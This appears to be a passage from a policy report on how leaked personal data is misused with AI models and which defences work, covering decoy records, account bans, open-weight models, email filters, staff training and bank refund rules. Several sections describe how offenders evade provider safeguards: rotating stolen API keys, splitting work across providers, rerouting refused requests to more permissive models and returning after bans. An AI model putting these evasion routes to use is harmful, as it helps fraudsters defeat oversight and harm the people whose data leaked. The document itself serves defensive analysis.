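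An email address alone would be nearly useless as a fingerprint. Most of the addresses in the Carnival file had already leaked elsewhere, so most rows of an honest company's customer list would probably match too. A combination of details from one breach is more specific, but the company that lost the data still uses the same records. The internet provider Free, for example, would trigger a match whenever it used a model to write to a customer whose record was stolen. The model's provider could exempt Free's account, but it would also need to know which call centres, mailing agencies and debt collectors work for Free.

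Victims would also cause false alarms. Someone who receives an email quoting their bank account number may paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it is genuine. If the provider blocked every prompt containing leaked data, it would refuse to help the person it wanted to protect. A match could justify a closer look at the request, but not an automatic refusal.

The check would also create privacy risks. The provider would have to obtain stolen files and keep codes derived from them. If the codes leaked, a thief might recover short identifiers such as phone numbers by computing the code for every possible number, unless the provider had mixed in a secret key. The provider would also have to search all its users' prompts for personal data, and any log of the matches would show who had written about whom.

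Decoy records would avoid some of these problems. A company could add invented customers to its database and give the model's provider a list of them. Nobody has an honest reason to write to a person who does not exist, so finding one of these names in a prompt from an outside account would suggest that the database has leaked. Security researchers have long used similar traps. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists dummy database records among the established kinds, along with fake accounts, files and passwords.

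The closest work on language models seems to be *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which places false login credentials where an AI agent can read them and raises an alarm if the agent leaks one. It is meant to catch agents that give away secrets, not users who bring stolen records, but the same reasoning can be applied to a customer file. If a file contains *m* real customers and *k* decoys, a randomly chosen record is a decoy with probability *k*/(*m* + *k*). If the provider misses a share β of the decoys in prompts, the chance of at least one alarm after *n* independently chosen records is

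1 − (1 − (1 − β) × *k*/(*m* + *k*))<sup>*n*</sup>

If one in every 1,000 records is a decoy and no decoy goes undetected, a fraudster who writes to 500 people has a 39% chance of triggering an alarm, and one who writes to 5,000 has a 99% chance. On average, the first alarm would come at the 1,000th record. Decoys could therefore reveal a large campaign, but would rarely stop the email to any particular person.

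The decoys also have to look real without copying anyone. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* generates false credentials from patterns in real ones and adds random noise to limit the influence of any single original. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) warns that attackers can train models on leaked password databases to pick out entries that are probably false. Invented customers might also stand out because real people often appear in several leaks, while a decoy would usually appear in only one.

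Decoys would protect only data that criminals have not yet stolen. Companies cannot add invented customers to the copies of the Free and Carnival files already in circulation.

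## Account bans, stolen access and open-weight models

A single request for the washing-machine notice looks the same whether it comes from the shop or from someone who bought the shop's customer file, but a month of requests would probably look different. The shop writes to its own customers under its own name. A fraudster might write as an appliance shop one day and as a bank the next, each time linking to a website registered the week before. A marketing agency also writes for many companies, but it usually has a website, a payment card in its own name and clients who can vouch for it.

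### What an account's history adds

A provider can combine weak signs of fraud the way a linkage program combines matching fields. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster, and the provider looks for signs that are each twice as common in fraudsters' accounts as in honest ones. A single sign raises the chance that an account is fraudulent from 0.1% to 0.2%, too small a change to be useful. Ten independent signs multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 51%.

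If the fraudster spreads the same work over five accounts, so that each shows only two signs, the chance for each account falls back to 0.4%. This gives fraudsters a reason to rotate accounts and providers a reason to link them. Real signs are not independent, because someone who writes one urgent letter tends to write others, so this calculation overstates the evidence from ten signs.

### From a signal to a ban

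In September 2026, Anthropic described how its investigations begin. Some start when a classifier blocks a request and staff look at the rest of the account. Others start with unusual metadata, which is information about an account and its connections rather than the text of its prompts. Outsiders also send tips. After OpenAI warned Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, Anthropic found an account writing batches of exactly 50 posts about Kenyan politics, made to look like the views of ordinary citizens.

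Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people run. A French advertising agency had created about 70 fake news websites that seemed independent, but they all used the same hosting setup, which led Anthropic to a single Claude account. In another case, logins to a new account came through the same proxies (computers that pass on other people's traffic) used by a group that Anthropic had already banned.

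Anthropic tries to ban such groups as a whole, because operators who lose one account can continue on another. It updates its automatic detection to recognize their habits if they return, and shares domain names, network addresses and similar clues with other AI companies, platforms and authorities. It can also require users to verify their identity when their accounts show signs of abuse.

### What the provider has to keep and read

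A classifier can check a prompt without storing it, but an investigator needs the earlier prompts, so the provider has to store them for some time. Anthropic lists data retention as a condition for offering its riskiest biology capabilities safely. Some business customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which nobody stores their prompts. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want these agreements, but they would also help someone with stolen records avoid detection. One platform that served researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude used such an agreement to hide what the researchers were asking.

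Searching stored prompts exposes mostly innocent people. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search for misuse of leaked data would also turn up debt collectors, clinics and worried recipients of phishing emails, along with the private details of everyone they mentioned.

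Keeping logs also creates new copies of the leaked data. If a fraudster pastes in 10,000 customer records, the provider's logs then contain those records, and investigators may need to keep them as evidence. The customers have probably never dealt with the provider, and a thief who broke into its logs could steal their details a second time. Identity checks carry a similar risk. The driving licences that Nexus offered for sale came from an identity-verification company.

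### Working on someone else's account

Companies that build a model into their software identify themselves to the provider with an *API key*, a secret code that accompanies each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model in the company's name and at its expense. Developers sometimes leave keys in published code or apps by mistake, and criminals run automated searches for them. In every case of key theft that Anthropic described, the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems.

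The builder of fafsearch worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, partly for further break-ins and, in the Soraki operator's case, to keep developing the card shop. Stolen keys are a problem for investigators because the account belongs to an honest company, so its history, payment details and identity check are all genuine. The provider can cancel the key, but banning the account would cut off the victim.

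Stealer logs can also supply this kind of access. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude and installed software on its customers' computers that copied their logins, including those for AI services. It then sold the Claude logins to other resellers. A single infected device can therefore give criminals both its owner's personal data and an account they can use to exploit other people's data. The group also secretly sent its customers' requests to a model other than Claude, so some people who think they are misusing a particular model may never have reached it.

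Resellers who do provide the real model mix the requests of unrelated people in one account, so a pattern that would stand out in one person's account may be hard to spot. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Once the provider recognizes the reseller, however, a single ban cuts off all the reseller's customers, including any whose misuse the provider had not noticed.

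### Divided work and quick returns

The studio behind the dating apps split the work among models from different companies. Claude wrote the fake profiles' messages. A small model from another provider suggested replies for the paid workers to send and rated the attractiveness of faces, and an image-editing model produced the profile pictures. Each provider saw only part of the work until Anthropic told the others what it had found. Someone with leaked data could split the work in the same way, using one model to join the records and another to write the letters. The company whose model wrote the letters would see names and order numbers, but not the file they came from.

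Bans often stop people only briefly. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the researchers' platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and had modified the platform to send more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. A person in rural Bangladesh who produced fabricated news went through 29 Claude accounts. People affiliated with Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's answers to train other models, lost nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved to a second set.

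These cases are among those Anthropic considered especially notable, so they probably overstate how persistent the average offender is. A small-time fraudster who gives up after losing an account would not make an interesting case study. Nobody has published the share of banned users who return.

### The Malian system

Even a permanent ban comes too late if the operator no longer needs the model. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognize a speaker who changes SIM cards. It also matches people against the national biometric register.

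In Mali, an intelligence officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records the dossiers draw on, but a consultant set up the system to produce them without one. The state collected this data itself, so it was not leaked, but the system works in the same way as a criminal lookup service with a language model attached. It joins records from many sources and summarizes what they reveal about one person.

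Claude helped design Lakana 360, but a model on the agency's own computers writes the dossiers. Anthropic could therefore see the system being built, but not the people being monitored. The ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but did not stop Lakana 360, which runs without it. Earlier detection might have delayed the project.

### Models that nobody can ban

After the web searches, Czybik and colleagues ran the rest of their experiment with small downloaded models on a single graphics processor. They used no hosted model, so no AI company received a prompt with anyone's details or had an account to investigate or ban.

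The team had used a hosted model earlier, because the small models often wrote badly structured emails at first. To fix this, the team trained them further on examples that GPT-4o had written about invented people. OpenAI might have noticed those requests, but it had only that one chance, before any real person was involved. Current open-weight models write much better and probably don't need this help. The search engine was the only outside company that handled the employees' addresses while the team prepared the emails, and a fraudster with a joined set of leaked records could prepare them without it.

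Developers train many open-weight models to refuse harmful requests. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, notes that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist manipulative prompts. Like leaked data, copies that people have already downloaded cannot be withdrawn.

The largest open-weight models are harder to run privately. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 gigabytes even at four bits each. That is more than eleven times the memory of the processor Czybik's team used. Most people would have to rent a powerful server or pay a company that hosts the model, and that company could monitor its customers too.

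Hosted versions of open-weight models may also be less private than users expect. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude within ten days, so prompts meant for Kimi reached Anthropic's servers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are now a few months behind hosted models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a hosted model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. In May, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January.

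The gap between open-weight and hosted models is similar or somewhat larger for agent work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after hosted ones, so at any one time hosted models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 matched a hosted model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on long, multi-step exercises. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

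Other tests show larger gaps. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that gap for the newer GLM-5.3. In April, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

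There is less evidence on persuasion, and it is older. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest persuaders, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the models were persuading a small language model rather than people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested people and found that leading models from late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which earlier models had only equalled. Open-weight models have since matched those leading models in general ability, though that doesn't prove they are equally persuasive.

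A lag of a few months may matter less for persuasion than for hacking. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, but they had only twelve estimates, so they could have missed a modest difference, and they included no open-weight models. Someone with a downloaded model can also train it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training can make a model substantially more persuasive, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes a 2024 method that produced a model more persuasive than GPT-4. None of the phishing experiments compared current open-weight models with the best hosted ones.

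### The argument that provider defences are futile

Small downloaded models can already write personalized phishing emails for three cents each, and much better downloadable models are now available. A fraudster whom a provider refuses or bans can switch to one of these. Meanwhile, honest users face mistaken refusals, stored prompts and identity checks. On this view, strict providers lose fraudulent customers without reducing fraud.

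Whether this is right depends on what blocked fraudsters do next. Let *H* be the number of clicks that a fraudster would get from 1,000 delivered emails with an unrestricted hosted model, *A* the number with the best unguarded alternative, and *G* the number with a generic email. If a share *r* of blocked fraudsters switch to the alternative and the rest send generic emails, blocking prevents

*H* − (*rA* + (1 − *r*)*G*)

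clicks per 1,000 emails. Suppose that the best hosted model can match the human expert in Braunschweig, so that *H* is 242. The generic emails got 59 clicks per 1,000 from people with a web presence, and the team's small models got 104. If all blocked fraudsters switched to those small models, blocking would prevent 138 clicks. If current open-weight models get 220, it would prevent only 22. But if half the fraudsters went back to generic emails instead, it would still prevent about 103.

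When everyone switches, the result is *H* − *A*, the hosted model's uplift over the best unguarded alternative. Comparing the hosted model with a generic email would give 183 clicks, which greatly overstates what a provider can prevent. For someone with leaked data, the best alternative may be a template. The senders of the fake Amazon emails used one, so no AI company could have stopped them.

### Why criminals still use hosted models

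There is a market in stolen keys and logins for Claude. Criminals would have little reason to steal this access if free models were as good for every purpose. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 had used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. A Chinese military researcher who already had a model running on an internal network still used Claude to write targeting software. These users evidently found that the hosted model gave better results or was less trouble to use.

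This is good evidence that *r* is below 1 for some offenders, but it does not show how far below. Providers can count only their own users, so nobody counts people who run downloaded models at home. There is also direct evidence of switching. The researchers' platform automatically sent requests elsewhere when it predicted that Claude would refuse. Staff at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's best public model, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. For many users, the best alternative to a strict hosted model may be a less strict hosted model.

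If criminals choose hosted models for their quality, they should switch to open-weight models as those catch up, but many will stay if they choose hosted models for convenience. A switch to open-weight models could explain the fall in phishing among the banned accounts, but there are several other possible explanations.

### Tools that may need a stronger model

An account ban should hinder someone building a search tool over leaked files more than someone writing an email, because the gap between open-weight and hosted models is generally wider on long tasks. An email is short, while a search tool requires thousands of lines of code, a database and many repairs. Both fafsearch and Soraki relied on Claude, which fits this prediction, but neither case shows that a weaker model would have failed.

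Even if this was true when fafsearch was built in the spring of 2026, it may not be true now. By Raschka's measure, Claude Fable 5 was the first publicly available hosted model to reach 323, in June. Amazon Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download, score at least that high. Someone starting today could therefore use an open-weight model with greater general ability than any model the builder of fafsearch could have had.

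A provider's strongest models may therefore have an advantage for building such tools, but each one keeps it for only a few months. Those months are most useful if defenders act during them, and less useful where lookup services already exist, as in France, because a fraudster can use one without building anything. Identifying anonymous writers no longer seems to require a hosted model, since the open-weight Kimi K3 was among the best in Wen and Li's test.

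Providers may have some influence over how quickly the alternatives improve. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in which Alibaba's operators collected Claude's answers, partly to train their Qwen models. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on its answers. Blocking such collection might keep *A* lower for longer, but Anthropic does not estimate the size of the effect.

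### The price of a replacement account

Account bans raise a fraudster's costs, but the increase may be too small to matter. Suppose a replacement account costs $20, including a false identity. If each personalized email brings in about 32 cents, as in the earlier estimate, and costs 3 cents, the fraudster recovers the price of the account after about 70 emails. A ban after 1,000 emails would add only 2 cents to the cost of each one.

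To make this fraud unprofitable, the provider would have to detect it within the first 70 emails, when there is little history to examine, or make new accounts much more expensive. Identity checks can raise the cost for people who register their own accounts, but they do much less against a key stolen from a verified company. Good spam filters might make the clicks worth less, which would give the provider more time to detect the fraud.

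Delay matters most for messages that depend on recent events. Customers received texts within two days of the news about Revolut, and a sender who lost a week would have missed the period when customers most expected to hear from the bank. A week's delay makes no difference to a message that relies on a birth date or an old order number. In Anthropic's cases, several operators returned quickly, which suggests that bans delay determined people only briefly. There are no comparable figures for casual fraudsters, whom a ban would be more likely to discourage.

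### Seeing an operation before its victims do

An AI provider may see someone preparing fraudulent messages, whereas a bank or an email company usually sees the fraud only when the messages arrive. Anthropic reports that it closed the French agency's account before the agency's network of false news sites had built a real audience, although the sites had already published at least 8,913 articles. It also banned a company that was still piloting a tool to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf.

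The evidence that early action prevented harm is weaker. Most of the influence operations Anthropic found attracted little genuine attention, and some might have failed even without a ban. In the cases most closely related to leaked data, the provider did not act before people were affected. Fafsearch was already online, and users of the dating apps were already talking to invented people.

Even if every blocked fraudster switches to another model, a provider that finds a stolen customer file in an account can still tell the company that lost it, perhaps before the company has noticed the theft. The company could then warn its customers about messages that quote their records, whichever model or template the sender uses. Anthropic says it contacted victims of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, but does not say how many already knew about the thefts.

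This benefit depends on criminals continuing to use hosted models. A ban stops the current work, but it may push the operator to a downloaded model, which no provider can monitor. Investigators can learn more by watching an account longer, but meanwhile the operator may be writing to more people.

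## Defences that do not depend on the model

A fraudster who runs a downloaded model or fills in a template has no AI provider to refuse the request or close the account. But the message has to reach somebody, that person has to believe it, and the money has to leave a bank account. Mail services, websites, employers and banks can each intervene at one of these steps, and their effects multiply. If personalization raises clicks 1.8-fold, as it did among comparable people in Braunschweig, banks and websites can cancel the gain by making each click 44% less likely to end in a loss.

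### Making leaked facts useless as proof

Criminals can use leaked facts to pose as a customer when dealing with a bank, or as the bank when contacting a customer. Organizations can stop the first use on their own by no longer accepting those facts as proof of identity.

Leaked passwords and card numbers are the easiest to replace, because the organization can issue new ones. In 2025 UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, returned 2,774,022 compromised card numbers to their issuers so that the issuers could act before anyone used the cards (*Annual Fraud Report 2026*, 2026). Replacing a bank account number is more trouble, because the customer has to give the new one to an employer, a landlord and every company that collects a direct debit.

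People can't change their birth date after it leaks. A company can still use a birth date or national identity number to find the right customer record, as it would use a name, but a call centre that accepts either as proof of identity will let in anyone who has the Carnival file. The company could instead ask the caller to confirm the request in an app on a phone already linked to the customer's account. Scanned documents have the same weakness as birth dates, especially now that criminals sell licence scans made in three kinds of light. Adding a video of the customer's face helps less than it used to, because fraudsters can feed a fake video into the check. A chip in an identity document can offer better proof by signing a fresh request with a secret key that never leaves the chip and isn't in a scan of the document.

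Czybik and colleagues recommend that all critical services require a second proof of identity besides the password. The common version, a code sent by text message, stops someone who has only a leaked password, but a fake website can ask for the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds.

*Passkeys* close this gap. When a user registers, their device creates two linked keys, gives the public one to the website and keeps the private one. At each login the website sends a random number, and the device uses the private key to sign it together with the address of the site requesting the login. A copy of Amazon's login page at another address can't obtain a signature that Amazon will accept, however convincing the email that led the user there. The user also has no password to type in by mistake. Passkeys would have protected the accounts of people who clicked on the fake Amazon emails,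 but not the card details that some versions requested. They also don't protect a session cookie copied from an infected device, or an account that anyone can recover by giving a birth date.

Stolen login details appear to have become less profitable in Britain even as more of them circulate. Losses from internet banking fraud, in which criminals use compromised details to enter accounts, fell from £159.7 million in 2020 to £52.6 million in 2025. Some of that fall came from customers moving to banking apps, where losses rose from £21.6 million to £43.9 million, but the combined total fell by 47%. UK Finance does not say how much of the overall fall is due to better login methods.

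Over the same period, losses from *authorised payment fraud*, in which criminals trick customers into sending the money themselves, rose by 37% to £576.4 million. Here the criminal has to convince the customer rather than the bank, so the bank can't prevent the fraud by changing what it accepts from callers as proof of identity. It can give customers a better way to check who is contacting them, such as an app that shows whether the bank is really on the phone, so that they don't have to treat a correct account number as proof.

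None of this helps against threats of exposure. They work because the fact is true and the victim wants to keep it private, so it makes no difference which facts a bank or website accepts. A clinic can't change the diagnosis in a stolen file, even if it gives the patient a new number. The exception is a bluff, such as the emails that quoted an old password as evidence of a secret video, which stop being convincing once the recipient knows where the password came from. Criminals can also still use leaked account balances to choose victims.

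### Filtering the messages

Unlike a model asked to write the washing-machine notice, a mail service can check which server sent the email, how old the linked website is and how many other users received something similar.

The Braunschweig university's commercial filter made little use of such clues, flagging only one of 3,949 emails. Czybik and colleagues note that the filter could have recognized the campaign by its sender names, because the models chose them from a fixed list. A criminal who noticed that the filter was blocking those names could have the model invent new ones.

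Language models can also filter emails. Heiding and colleagues had two models rate how suspicious 381 emails were and counted every score above 50% as a warning.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 18 | 11% | 0% |
| Phishing by models, for real people | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| Phishing by models, for invented people | 250 | 2% to 50%, depending on the writer | 100% |
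| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 69% | 81% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails, including all the personalized ones, while GPT-4o missed most of the personalized ones. Both models are now old, and current ones are probably better at both detecting and writing phishing emails. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, which is encouraging because leaked facts about the recipient don't make the address more plausible. But that clue is missing when a criminal writes from a real company's hacked account.

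The absence of false alarms is the weakest part of the result, because the test included only 18 genuine emails. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine email in ten would pass all 18 about 15% of the time.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters here, as it did for filters on requests to a model. Suppose an employee receives 2,000 genuine emails a month (100 on each of 20 working days) and one personalized phishing email. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 20 of the genuine emails, and one with GPT-4o's rate of 11% would flag 220. Flagging only one would require a rate of 0.05%. To be reasonably sure that a detector was that good, researchers would need to test it on about 6,000 genuine emails and get no false alarms.

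It is hard to judge how useful a filter would be from its detection rate without also knowing its false-alarm rate. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector that caught 98.96% of model-written phishing in an 11-month study of about 9,000 staff members, but its summary of that study doesn't report how many genuine emails were wrongly flagged.

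*User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) reports that language models used alone often flag too many genuine emails. It proposes showing the model a few genuine emails that the same user received earlier, along with the reputation of any linked websites. This should help the model recognize an unusual request, even one with correct personal details. Someone who had stolen the user's mailbox could imitate the earlier emails, but would still need a link to a website with a good reputation.

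A model's instructions also affect how well it detects phishing. In Heiding's test, models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its purpose, though Mistral then flagged many genuine emails too. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that some email agents, which handle messages on a user's behalf, failed more than 97% of the time under instructions chosen to make them fail. A company that buys such an agent can't assume it will match a published detection rate under the company's own settings.

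Cost is another obstacle. Heiding and colleagues put the price of screening 1,000 emails at $3 to $9 and estimate that most models would already prevent more losses than they cost, but this depends on how common phishing is. If each delivered personalized phishing email causes an expected loss of 32 cents, as estimated earlier, screening pays for itself only when at least one email in about 107 is phishing at the lower price, or one in 36 at the higher price. For the employee in the example, the rate is one in 2,001. A mail service could save money by sending only emails from unknown senders to the model, and a company that could lose its whole network to one stolen password has reason to pay more.

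Email filters also protect only one route to the victim. According to UK Finance, 1% of authorised payment fraud cases in 2025 started with an email, accounting for 7% of losses. Phone calls and text messages accounted for 17% of cases and 28% of losses, and online sources such as social media and marketplaces accounted for 66% of cases and 32% of losses. These figures depend on victims knowing how the fraud began, and they exclude cases where criminals used stolen passwords to get into accounts. Still, they suggest that a leaked phone number may be more useful than a leaked email address for this kind of fraud.

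### Training people to recognize deception

Most large employers teach their staff to recognize phishing, often by sending imitation phishing emails and showing a training page to anyone who clicks. The best test of this method is a randomized trial by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months in 2023, a hospital system in San Diego sent ten different imitation emails to more than 19,500 employees. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training, or only an error page if they were in the control group.

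The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.6% of the control group clicking on a password notice and 31.0% on a notice about the vacation policy. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between clicking and how recently employees had completed their annual security course. In Braunschweig, personalization added about 4.5 points to the click rate, so if the two workplaces are comparable, this kind of training would offset less than half of that increase.

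The effect is small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were later 19% less likely to click than others who had received one. They may have learned something from it, or they may already have been more careful.

Two other large trials also found little or no benefit. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) tested voluntary training in a trial with over 14,000 participants at one company. In the training group, 801 people clicked on at least two emails, compared with 647 without training. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reported a similar trial with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and found no significant effect. The difficulty of the email again mattered more than the training, with participants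 clicking on 7.0% of the emails that were easy to spot and 15.0% of the hard ones.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner through 2024. Anyone who fell for an imitation email had to finish a short course before returning to work, and the success rate of the emails halved within six months. Compulsory training may well work better than a page that people can close. But the researchers describe no untrained group for comparison, and the success rates of different emails ranged from 0% to 36%. If the later emails were less convincing, the rate would have dropped even without training.

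Their list of emails also supports the earlier finding that a personal detail has to fit the situation. The most successful email was a notice that a named colleague had mentioned the recipient in the company's project software, though only two of the 30 groups received it. A personalized warning about copyright on Instagram fooled 2.7% of recipients.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. After adjusting for lasting differences between people and for their earlier behaviour, they estimated that a click followed by the training page raised the chance of the next click by 1.4 to 7.1 points. Lasting differences would explain most of the 10.7-point gap if the increase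 was 1.4 points, but only about a third of it if the increase was 7.1 points.

Because everyone who clicked was sent to the page, Hydari and colleagues could not separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking. They suspect that clicking without any bad consequence makes some people bolder. The increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotions or explained how to report suspicious emails, so a better page might help. Meanwhile, an employer could give passkeys first to the people who click most often.

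None of these trials tested whether training helps against a message that quotes a secret fact. Teaching people to look for spelling mistakes and impersonal greetings could even make such a message seem safer. A more suitable lesson would be that knowing an order number doesn't prove the sender is the shop, and that the recipient should contact the shop through its own website. This would also work against a message with no mistakes.

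Companies could use breach notices to teach the same lesson to the people who need it, if they send them sooner than Carnival did. Besides advising customers to change their passwords, a notice could list the stolen details and warn that a stranger may quote them. But fraudsters can imitate these notices, so a real one should not ask the customer to click on anything.

### Stopping or refunding the payment

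Banks have an advantage over message filters and message recipients because they can judge a payment without judging the message that prompted it. A fraudster's knowledge of the victim doesn't change the name on the receiving account or its history.

British banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. The largest banking groups introduced these checks from 2020, covering around 90% of transactions on the UK's main payment systems. The checks should work best against invoice fraud, in which criminals who have often read the victim's email copy a real bill and change only the account number. Invoice fraud fell from 4,721 cases in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025, while all authorised payment fraud rose from 154,614 cases to 248,070. This is the pattern we would expect if the checks worked, though other defences may have contributed.

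The checks are less useful when the victim has a reason to ignore a warning. Someone who believes they are talking to their bank's fraud department may accept that the "safe account" is in a stranger's name, particularly if the caller has just read out their recent transactions. Banks therefore also delay suspicious payments and have specialist staff call customers to talk them out of paying. Losses from criminals posing as police or bank staff fell 18% to £55.5 million in 2025. If leaked facts made these calls more convincing, better defences or other changes more than offset the effect that year.

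Since October 2024, the UK has also required banks and other payment firms to refund most consumers who fall for such frauds, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. As Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026, no other country requires this. Charging the receiving firm matters because that firm can spot money mules among its own customers.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, estimates that losses over the main payment system were 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud relative to their size reduced it by 52% to 94%, while the five with the least reduced it by at most 23%. This fits the idea that firms became more careful because they might have to pay. Firms with an unusually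 bad year would probably have improved somewhat without the rule, but not by that much.

UK Finance reports that losses rose 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict this, but it counts cases by the date a bank closed them. Victims of investment fraud often take more than a year to notice, so many of these cases began before the rule. Frontier Economics counts by payment date, so it can't yet judge frauds that take this long to notice.

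Whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs is less certain. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But losses on payments sent abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Nobody knows how much of that rise the rule caused by diverting fraudsters to those payments. If it caused all of it, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits by £10 million to £22 million. Frontier Economics considers its estimate conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

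Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already rising before the rule. The rule doesn't cover these payments either, so it offers little protection against frauds like those that followed the Coinbase theft.

Estimates of how much victims get back vary. Firms refunded 65% of all the domestic losses in the evaluation, up from 54% before the rule. The regulator, the PSR, says firms refund 97% of claims that fall under the rule. In its later figures, the share is 88% by value up to March 2026, including some losses that firms don't have to refund (PSR, 2026). In a survey by the PSR (2025), over a third of victims said they had received nothing, but about half of those had never asked for a refund.

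Some firms had feared that customers would become careless if they expected a refund. There is no evidence of this so far, perhaps because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025.

Singapore and Australia make companies pay only when they have failed in a duty. Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, a bank bears the loss from certain phishing frauds if it neglected its duties, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block the fraudulent text, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework doesn't cover payments that customers were tricked into making themselves. Australia passed a law in 2025 that imposes anti-fraud duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, with large fines for breaches.

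Including platforms and phone companies makes sense, since most of these frauds start on their services and British banks now pay for frauds they could not have foreseen. When UK Finance shared its intelligence with one large platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements. Sharing intelligence would help less against a private message to one person, because few others would see it.

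### Slowing the supply of new data

Laws can also reduce how much personal data there is to steal. In January 2026, California opened a system that lets residents send a single request telling every registered data broker to delete their records. Brokers had to start processing the requests in August and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. Deletion removes facts that a fraudster might otherwise buy or steal from a broker.

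But the law covers only companies that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. A cruise line or phone company can keep its own customers' records, which are what leaked in most of the cases described here. The law also won't make criminals delete files already stolen from a broker.

Regulators can fine companies for breaches of the data they collect. A French mobile operator, for example, had to pay €27 million. Such fines give other companies a reason to protect their records better and delete old ones. A verification company that deleted each licence scan after checking it would have little for a thief to copy. However, the data has usually been circulating for months or years by the time a regulator imposes a fine.

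These measures slow new leaks but do not remove data that has already leaked. Suppose that 10% of the usable leaked facts go out of date each year and new leaks replace them. If laws halved the rate of new leaks, the amount of usable data would fall to 95% of its original level after one year and about 80% after five. Birth dates never go out of date, so the number of leaked birth dates would continue to grow, though more slowly.
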